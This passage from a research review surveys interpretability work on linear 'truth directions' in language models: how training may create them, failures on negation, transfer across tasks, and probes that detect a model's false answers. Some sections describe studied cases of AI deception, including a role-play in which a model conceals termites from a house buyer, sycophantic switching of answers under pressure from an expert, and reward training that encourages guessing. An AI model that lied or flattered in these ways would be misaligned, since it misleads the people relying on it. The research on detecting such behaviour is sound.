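After normalization, a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones. At the attribute's position, the residual stream also holds the attribute's own vector and the position vector, each of length 1, and averaging over two positions halves the sum above. W's contributions from the position vectors cancel if their coefficients are equal. The squared norm is then 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. Normalization divides the vector by its norm, so the part along the position vector, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 1/√2 = 0.71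 for true pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones. A probe on this one number, with its boundary at 0.64, classifies every pair correctly.

The same step makes the model's prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one, as minimizing the loss requires. Suppose the next subject is "Italy". After "France, Paris", only the score for "Rome" stands out. After "France, Madrid", the leftover u(Paris) gives "Paris" the same score as "Rome", and the larger norm shrinks both scores.

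Training produces this matrix because normalization fixes the length of the vector, so a model can raise the right token's score either by adding to it or by removing something else. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the model, two training steps on the first attribute and one on the second are enough to produce all four terms. The proof holds even if every training sequence is true, so a truth direction could in principle arise in a network never trained on a false statement, though this turned out to depend on holding attention fixed.

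### Memory first, truth later

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the whole model, including the embeddings and the attention pattern. The model had one layer and used vectors of 256 numbers. It learned about 512 subjects from data in which 99% of the sequences were true.

Training went through two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty in both true and false sequences. Little changed until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, when a linear probe could suddenly distinguish true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attribute with near certainty in false sequences. This order makes sense, since the model has to memorize the correct attribute before it can compare another attribute with it.

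With trainable embeddings, the cancellation occurred along the direction of greatest variation, where the vectors of a subject and its correct attribute became approximately opposite and so averaged close to zero. Probes succeeded after normalization, but before it they did no better than always guessing the majority class. In four out of five training runs with three-layer models, the model computed the truth signal at the first attribute and then copied it to the next subject.

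The signal still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true, though later in training, but it did not appear when all of them were true. In that case, the first pair contains nothing useful, so a model with trainable attention learns to ignore it and never makes the comparison.

Real sentences gave similar results. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 25 most frequent relations in CounterFact, such as the language a person speaks, and made false statements by replacing the correct value with another from the same relation. They joined statements in pairs that were either both true or both false, and used them to train ordinary small transformers with feed-forward networks and two, five or nine layers. The models again memorized quickly and learned to separate true from false later, doing so almost perfectly by the end. Each model learned from a single relation, though, so the experiment doesn't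 explain why a probe trained on number comparisons can work on Spanish translations.

### Signs of the mechanism in larger models

If large models track truth because true statements tend to be followed by other true ones, then false statements in the context should lower their confidence in correct answers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 128 sets of statements about the languages people speak. When two false statements came before the sentence to be completed, the model gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones.

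They also steered the model by adding three times the mass-mean direction to the activations at layer 11, where probes were most accurate. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The truth direction therefore affects recall in this setting, as the hypothesis predicts. But the context and the final sentence were always about languages, so a model could have learned from the prompt only that names and languages don't match here, without representing anything as general as falsehood.

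Pythia-6.9B offers a different kind of evidence, because its developers saved copies of the model throughout training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy CounterFact statements in true and in false contexts. They recorded how often it completed the last statement correctly, how much more spread out its predictions were in a false context (the entropy gap), and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart:

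| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases in the late growth of the entropy gap, which continued after memorization had levelled off. The phases are hard to distinguish early in training. By step 3,000, the gap had reached 42% of its final size, while correct completions had reached only 28% of their final level, so false contexts had an effect before memorization was complete. The researchers suggest that the overlap occurs because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data.

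The small model's detailed mechanism was not found in Pythia. The researchers saw no evidence there that normalization creates the separation, which built up gradually over many layers. They present the small model as showing one way training could produce a truth signal, and probably not the only one.

A more basic limit is that the correct attribute of a subject in the artificial data is the one that most often follows it. If most sequences had paired France with Madrid, the same training would have produced a signal that marked "France, Madrid" as true. The artificial errors are also random, so no particular error is common. In real text, many people often make the same mistake about the same subject, and a mechanism that compares a statement with the most familiar version would then mark the mistake as true.

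### Truthful sources

A slightly older explanation depends on who wrote the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, note that text on the internet comes from many sources, from public health agencies to conspiracy sites. Reliable sources resemble each other in that they may, for example, write more formally or agree on certain facts. The paper calls this group a truthful persona. A model that recognizes the persona early in a text can better predict the rest, including what it says about new subjects.

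A truth signal can exist before there is any statement to judge. Joshi and colleagues gave questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to Alpaca, a version of Meta's original LLaMA trained to follow instructions. A linear probe predicted from the activations for the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, which is modest but better than guessing. Since the answer did not exist yet, the probe was probably detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

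Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. The share of truthful answers to other questions, about unrelated facts, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers reduced it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions gave no such improvement, so practice at answering doesn't explain the gain. They concede that part of it may come from a quirk of the test, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

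The most controlled test used invented arithmetic. Each equation began with an agent's name, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, so that 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition, true) or 1 (subtraction, false). In one corpus, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator, and others almost always used the false one. In another, each agent used the true meaning for a different set of operators. Small transformers trained on the first corpus predicted true answers from truthful agents even for operators they had never seen those agents use, but those trained on the second did not. In one case, transformers trained on the second corpus predicted false answers from the most truthful agent because the most similar agent in the training data used the operator's false meaning.

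Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from these models' activations, whichever agent was speaking. The models seem to compute both and then choose between them according to the persona. If large models do the same, further training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they choose, without teaching them any facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a simple, measurable version of the persona account, but the two explain different findings. Nothing in the wording of the four-token sequences marks a false one, so the model has to compare the content with its memory. That comparison can explain why the model separates "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Peru", which have the same style. The persona account can't explain this separation by style alone, but it explains how the quality of an answer can be predicted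 from the question. A model could easily use both, since it can learn about the author from a falsehood it recognizes and use what it knows about the author to predict the next statement.

### Is reality the simplest predictor?

A broader argument, which applies even when authors are not consistently right or wrong, is that something like a concept of reality is the most efficient way to predict varied text. Suppose the hikers in a story all expect to cross a bridge that a flood has washed away overnight. To predict what they find at the river, a model needs to keep track of what happened to the bridge, because the hikers are all wrong about it. Tracking reality helps with much other text too, because lies, errors and novels mostly depart from it in only a few respects; a fantasy novel, for example, still has wet water. A model would need far more memory to store a separate world for every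 author than to store one world and a short list of departures from it.

The argument makes it plausible that models track states of affairs separately from anyone's beliefs about them, but it is weaker as an account of truth. The bridge is missing only within the story, and a model has to track fictional facts in the same way as real ones. Vampire lore is consistent across thousands of texts, so a model could store it compactly too. Joshi and colleagues left open whether the true version of events is easier to learn, because true and false answers were equally hard in their arithmetic experiments.

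Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this directly by training transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Many earlier comparisons had pitted the correct answer against a single wrong one, which is misleading. If errors can take ten forms, a model that merely copies the frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%, and it wins every such comparison without favouring truth at all. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong ones together:

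> share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model with no preference scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. The second score was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters scored 54 to 57% with random errors and about 50% with the consistent rule. Frequency had a larger effect. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

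The study began with the idea, which Krestnikov has since withdrawn, that truth wins because it is easier to compress. If so, the correct solution should win more often when the false rule has more constants to memorize. Instead, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3% as the number of constants rose from 1 to 64.

These results come from small models in a single-author preprint, and they measure which answer a model favors, not what it represents. A false rule about one type of problem is also easy to learn, since nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. In real text, a false claim about the location of Paris would conflict with train timetables, weather reports and the biographies of French painters, and the economy argument relies on such conflicts. Still, the results count against a built-in preference for truth in the training objective. They suggest that the answer a model favors depends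 mostly on consistency and frequency in the training text, and that true answers have an advantage to the extent that they are more consistent and more frequent.

### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the kind of later training in which a model's score depends on whether its answers are right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the objective in its standard form. For a question x with a reference answer y*, the model produces an answer y, and training maximizes the average of

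> R(y, y*) = 1 if y matches y*, and 0 otherwise

Unlike the next-token loss, this formula refers to correctness, so it would push the model towards the right answer even if most documents gave the wrong one.

The reward can only adjust what the model already produces. A typical method generates a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If correct answers receive 1 and wrong answers 0, and two out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, because their reward is 0.75 above average, and the wrong ones less likely, because theirs is 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the comparison gives no reason to change the model.

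*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checkers for determining whether an answer is correct: software that compares mathematical expressions, tests for computer code, proof checkers and, for factual questions, a database. They have an advantage over human raters, who, according to *EvidenceRL* (2026), often reward plausible answers over verifiable ones. But passing a check doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a database can contain errors. Many questions also have no exact reference answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tries to solve this problem by constructing a reward from only the question and the model's answer.

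The reward usually depends only on the end result. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a reward based on whether the final answer is correct, so a solution that reaches the right number through false intermediate statements gets the same reward as a sound one. For longer factual texts, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a stricter reward that compares a response with retrieved documents and penalizes any inconsistency.

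Rewarding only correct answers also teaches a model to guess when it is uncertain. If it has a 30% chance of being right, it gets 0.3 on average for guessing and 0 for admitting that it doesn't know. One remedy in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* is to have the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and to score both. If the penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), a model that is right 30% of the time loses 0.7 on average when it claims certainty and 0.21, the lowest possible average, when it states 30%. To score well, the model needs an internal estimate of whether its answer is correct, which is much closer to a truth signal than anything the next-token loss requires. The method in *Trust, But Verify* (2025) requires such an estimate even more directly, because it trains the model to judge its own solutions while it learns to solve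 the problems, with the checker's verdict as the standard for both.

Models that write out their reasoning carry information about whether they have succeeded. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took three open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and subtracted the activations at the start of the reasoning from those at the end. It averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions, then classified each new solution by which average its own difference was nearer to. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this rule was right about 81% of the time for the 1.5-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that judged only the final part of each solution, was right 59% of the time for the smaller of the two and 80% for the larger. But the rule recognized only 51% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions.

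It is less clear that the rewards create this information. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports a similar signal and leaves its origin to future research. In the model Lee and colleagues studied, the heads that check sums against a target already had a similar role before the puzzle training. This finding and the arithmetic models that held both answers at once suggest that training on rewards may often strengthen a signal that training on prediction had already produced, and give it more influence over what the model writes.

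## How far one truth direction reaches

The probes that worked on both number comparisons and Spanish words are evidence that a large model doesn't have a separate truth signal for each kind of fact, though these accounts of training don't rule that out. The results are much less consistent when statements differ in more than topic, for example when they contain a negation, take several steps to check, or come from the model itself in answer to a question.

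### Adding "not"

In the negation test by Levinstein and Herrmann, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on sentences with "not". The test sentences were about science and about companies. The researchers had trained the probes on other topics, and they took the activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
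|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Science, negated | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, negated, after extra training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated, after extra training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

The extra training used the affirmative version of every test statement, along with negated statements about the other topic.

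Five of the six scores before the extra training are below 50%. A probe that found nothing in negated statements would score about 50%, so these probes did pick up a signal but tended to label true statements false and false statements true. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not beyond them, such as "true and contains no negation".

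The second method they tested, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimize

> (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. On LLaMA 30b, the probes achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57%. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms as well as detecting truth does.

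### Two directions and four statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversed readings with a second direction. They call whether a statement is affirmative or negated its polarity. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their formula for an activation a is

> a ≈ μ + tG + tpP

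The vector μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

Suppose that G is (1, 0) and P is (0, 2). A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements finds the direction G + P, or (1, 2), because G and P always change together in its training data. After subtracting μ, four statements about Paris have these scores:

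| Statement | t | p | Activation | Score along G + P | Score along G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Peru | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong, while G alone gets all four right. In general, a true negated statement has the activation G − P, and its score is

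> (G − P)·(G + P) = |G|² − |P|²

So the result depends on which vector is longer. If P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated statements, and if G is longer, it labels them correctly. A probe can therefore fail on negated statements even if the model has a general truth direction, because the training data gave no way to isolate that direction.

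Bürger and colleagues estimated G and P from layer 12 activations of the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, using statements on six topics, each with a negated version. They fitted both vectors on five topics and tested them on the sixth. G separated true from false almost perfectly in both affirmative and negated statements. P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, the reversal that the formula predicts.

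They then looked for further dimensions by averaging the true and false activations separately for each topic and finding the directions along which these averages varied most. Two directions accounted for over 60% of the variation and nearly matched G and P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). No third direction stood out, even after they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or". Five other open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

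A classifier based on G and trained only on simple factual statements also distinguished clear lies from clear truthful replies in role-plays. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In one role-play, the model had to sell a house with hidden termites and told the buyer that it didn't know of any bug problems. The test had only 104 replies, though, and most of the lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. The classifier might partly have detected that reason, and only six honest replies came from such scenarios, too few to rule this out.

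Truth-related features span at least two dimensions. When Bürger and colleagues removed the plane of G and P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore also has truth-related features specific to cities. Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons varied only along G, as if "larger than" and "smaller than" had no polarity. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, however, true and false statements had separated along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison.

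### The same probe at every layer

Most of these studies chose one layer and analysed it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four chat models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks of increasing difficulty. The last column gives the share of all variation in the activations that lay along the probe's direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

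| Task | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting, 2 cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting, 5 cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
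| Two counts, 6 cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

A probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on new single facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, it separated true from false statements well in both forms. Tests on affirmative statements alone would not have revealed this difference between layers.

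The lengths of G and P explain the change. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, G accounted for more than P, whose share was shrinking. These shares roughly follow the squared lengths in the formula above, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should label true negations false and false ones true at layer 7, do no better than chance on them at layer 12, and classify them correctly at later layers.

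Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the computation, not how models represent truth throughout the network. In their view, the early activations mainly reflect whether the city and country belong together, and the model combines this with the "not" only later. Bürger and colleagues had chosen the layer where true and false statements differed most, which may have led them to the transition between these stages.

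Levinstein and Herrmann's result does not fit this account well. They took activations from the last nine layers, where P should have faded, but their probes still got negations backwards. They used an older model, more varied statements, a non-linear probe, and the token before the full stop, and any of these differences could have contributed. The claim that P fades has good support in small recent models but may not hold for every model.

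### Counting cities and checking sums

The layer at which true and false statements become separable also depends on the task. For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and for counting over five or six cities, the statements became separable only in much later layers, possibly because the model has to compute a result before it can compare it with the one in the statement. Counting over two cities followed the early pattern, probably because the model can check the two facts separately.

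Longer lists weakened the signal as well as delaying it. A probe trained and tested on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 1, while one trained and tested on five-city lists had 0.82. Nearly all of this drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three. The probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, barely above chance. The probe trained on five-city lists found a better direction for them, different from the one that works for two cities.

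The probes transferred better to a new subject than to harder problems. At layer 25, the probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest tasks about cities. It did much worse on sums with two operations and worse again on sums with three. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

It is unclear how much these results reflect truth directions rather than the models' ability to count and calculate. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer the same problems. If a model miscounts the German cities in a list, its activations may represent a false statement as true, and a probe scored against the correct count will be marked wrong. The harder statements were also longer. But neither the models' mistakes nor the length of the statements fully explains the gap between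 0.57 and 0.82, because both scores come from the same model on the same statements.

### Asking for a verdict

In the experiments above, Poulis and colleagues gave the models bare statements. They also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the end. For the three simplest tasks, the new truth directions were nearly orthogonal to those from bare statements, and a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy on these prompts at some layers. Differently worded questions gave very similar directions.

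The controls suggest that the change in the truth directions depends on "Answer:" as well as on the question. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions were again very similar to those from bare statements. Replacing the colon in "Answer:" with a full stop made almost no difference. When they replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." but kept "Answer:", the directions again differed from those for bare statements, though less than with a real question.

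The most important factor therefore seems to be whether the activation is read at a point where an answer is due. In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments, activations at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt both carried truth information, but only those at the end of the prompt already favoured tokens such as "true". The two nearly orthogonal directions may therefore belong to two stages, one that represents whether the statement is true and another that prepares a "Yes" or "No" answer.

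If so, different subjects should be more alike at the second stage, because the same two words answer every question. The Llama results fit this. With a question, the probe trained on sums with one operation went from 0.96 to 1.0 on the simplest city tasks, and the one trained on sums with two operations, which had transferred weakly, rose to 0.96. The nonsense sentence gave no such improvement. In the Gemma models, mainly the probes trained on the counting tasks improved. Transfer to the counting tasks remained poor in all four models.

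### The model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a broader negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three small open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, biology, short texts and arithmetic. They used another language model to mark each answer right or wrong against a reference, then trained a logistic probe to predict the mark from the activation at the end of the answer.

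Probes transferred between datasets of general-knowledge questions but usually failed elsewhere, and the biology and arithmetic probes transferred especially poorly. For most pairs of probes, the cosine between their directions was below 0.5. The pairs with higher cosines, such as the probes from two general-knowledge datasets with a cosine above 0.7, were also the pairs that transferred well. Across all pairs, cosine and transfer score had a correlation of 0.59.

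A second test forced each probe to use as few of the 3,584 numbers in an activation as possible. The probes remained just as accurate, but most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. This doesn't necessarily mean the probes rely on different information. When several numbers carry the same information, such a probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it can keep a different one for each dataset.

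More varied training did not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more elaborate classifier, with 16 small networks and a component that chose between them, did no better. The best weighted sum of the six other datasets' directions also fell short, so the seventh dataset's direction was not a mixture of those six.

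A probe trained on all seven datasets at once, however, was only slightly worse than the specialized ones, and the sum of the seven separate probes worked about equally well. An example with two tasks shows why. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers in biology have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those in arithmetic have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The biology probe is (1, 0) and the arithmetic probe is (0, 1), and each is useless for the other task. Their sum, (1, 1), gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every incorrect one a score of −1. So one direction can work for several tasks even if the model represents correctness completely differently in each.

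*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports the same lack of alignment in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. It compares the directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between -0.17 and 0.17.

### Cones instead of lines

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for directions by their effect on a model's answers. They gave Qwen and Gemma models simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. Adding a suitable direction to the activations for a false statement had to turn "No" into "Yes", and removing it from the activations for a true statement had to turn "Yes" into "No". The direction also had to leave the model's responses to unrelated instructions almost unchanged.

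They searched for up to five such directions at right angles to each other. If v₁ to vₖ are the directions, the cone consists of all their mixtures with no negative weights:

> λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ,  with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

If the directions really do the same job, any mixture should do it too. Yu and colleagues therefore tried 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often removing one turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one. The average rates, in per cent, were:

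| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models had five directions that almost always worked, while the two smallest had only one or two. These directions differ from G and P because every direction in a cone pushes the answer the same way, while P reverses its meaning when a statement contains "not".

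Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the mass-mean direction, which they call difference in means. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with this direction, and the other vectors had cosines of a few billionths. They take this as a sign that the mass-mean direction captures only one facet of truth. But two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Values millions of times smaller almost certainly come from the way the procedure constructs its vectors, so they aren't evidence of how the model represents truth.

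The five directions may also not be five representations of truth. If they were spare copies, the other four would still support the right answer after one was removed, yet removing a single mixture changed nearly every answer. They might be parts of one process that works only if all of them do. Or they might be different ways of pushing the model from "Yes" to "No", since the search rewarded that. When Yu and colleagues allowed any reply, the models sometimes said "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions affect more than two English words. But those replies could come from a representation of yes and no just as well as from one of true and false.

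### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the opposing camps can both be right. They hypothesize that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on a single domain finds a mixture of these, so it may fail in other domains even though a general direction exists.

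They tested this mainly on the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, with statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges an action such as telling a jury the correct information

Probes trained on any one type of statement worked well on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This transfer cannot come from adding up separate directions, because each probe was trained on only one type. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

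The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then asked again, posing as an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who preferred a different answer, and counted it as a lie if the model switched to that answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and gave it true and false statements to make. They counted the true statements as lies because those went against the instruction.

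Both labels are questionable. A model that defers to a professor may have been persuaded, and its new answer would then be mistaken or uncertain, but not a lie. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident or right to begin with, as a reasonable person would. In the expectation-inverted data, a probe for literal truth should rank nearly everything backwards and score close to 0. The score near 0.55 means the probes followed neither the literal truth nor the researchers' labels. The instruction to be dishonest therefore seems to have disrupted the truth signal.

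A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues see this as proof that a general direction exists. It is proof in the sense that a single direction separates true from false in every domain. But the biology and arithmetic example shows that such a direction can be just a sum of unrelated ones, and they accept this possibility when they discuss steering.

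They found further evidence for the spectrum by removing directions. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions found this way were all accurate across domains. After removing these and other directions shared by several domains, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the rest. In another test, they erased all linear information about one type of truth. Probes for the other types still classified statements of their own type perfectly, but no longer transferred to some of the others. In a model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the most weight.

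### Why angles can mislead

Ying and colleagues also explain why probes with very different directions can agree. Each activation they study has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the ordinary cosine between two probes. Suppose two probes are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the activations for different statements differ only in their first number. The cosine between the probes is 0.1, so they are nearly orthogonal, but they rank all statements identically.

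Their remedy is to weight each direction by how much the data vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, the Mahalanobis cosine of two probes a and b is

> a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

In the example, this measure is 1. Across all pairs of domains, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

The formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If a domain's own probe is almost perfect, another probe will do well there to the extent that its scores are similar. The measure is therefore close to a restatement of transfer, which makes the figure of 98% less surprising. It can't explain why some domains share a direction, but it does show that low cosines, such as those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, are poor evidence that a model represents truth separately for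 each task.

### Steering and further training

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect a model's answers by adding them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%.

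These effects were small, and they changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The test also favoured the specific directions, most of which came from factual statements, while the general one also had to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy direction was even more harmful than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the output. Such a direction could help monitor a model but not steer it.

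They also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, in the chat versions. The further training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to make its representation of sycophantic lying less like those of other kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues suggest this may be why chat models are more sycophantic, though the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only with more strongly constrained probes.

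### Which findings conflict

The apparent conflict between Azizian and colleagues and those who report general truth directions is mostly a difference in scope. A probe for given statements can succeed by reading whether the model represents them as true, but a probe for the model's own answers has to detect mistakes that the model may also represent as true. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe that reads this representation perfectly would mark that answer as correct. Catching the mistake requires signs of uncertainty or poor reasoning, and these may well differ between biology and arithmetic. So the probes of Azizian and colleagues could fail to transfer even in a model with a single truth direction for statements.

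Cones and single directions are also compatible, because many changes to the activations can alter an answer even if one direction is enough to read the truth of a statement. Bürger and colleagues' success with role-played lies doesn't contradict the failure on sycophancy either. Some of Ying and colleagues' probes also transferred to role-played lies, and giving in to an expert is a different situation from hiding termites in a role-play.

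Researchers disagree about whether P lasts. Bürger and colleagues present the plane of G and P as a universal feature of language models, while Poulis and colleagues describe it as a passing stage. They agree about layer 12, so comparing more models at every layer, using statements on several topics and their negations, could settle this.

The results also conflict over whether varied training produces a probe that works on new tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that six datasets were not enough. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere, while those trained on more than 40 transferred robustly. The number of datasets may explain the difference. The spectrum study's joint training on every domain can't settle the question, because the probe has already seen examples of the kind of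 lie it has to detect. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe might miss a new kind of deception.

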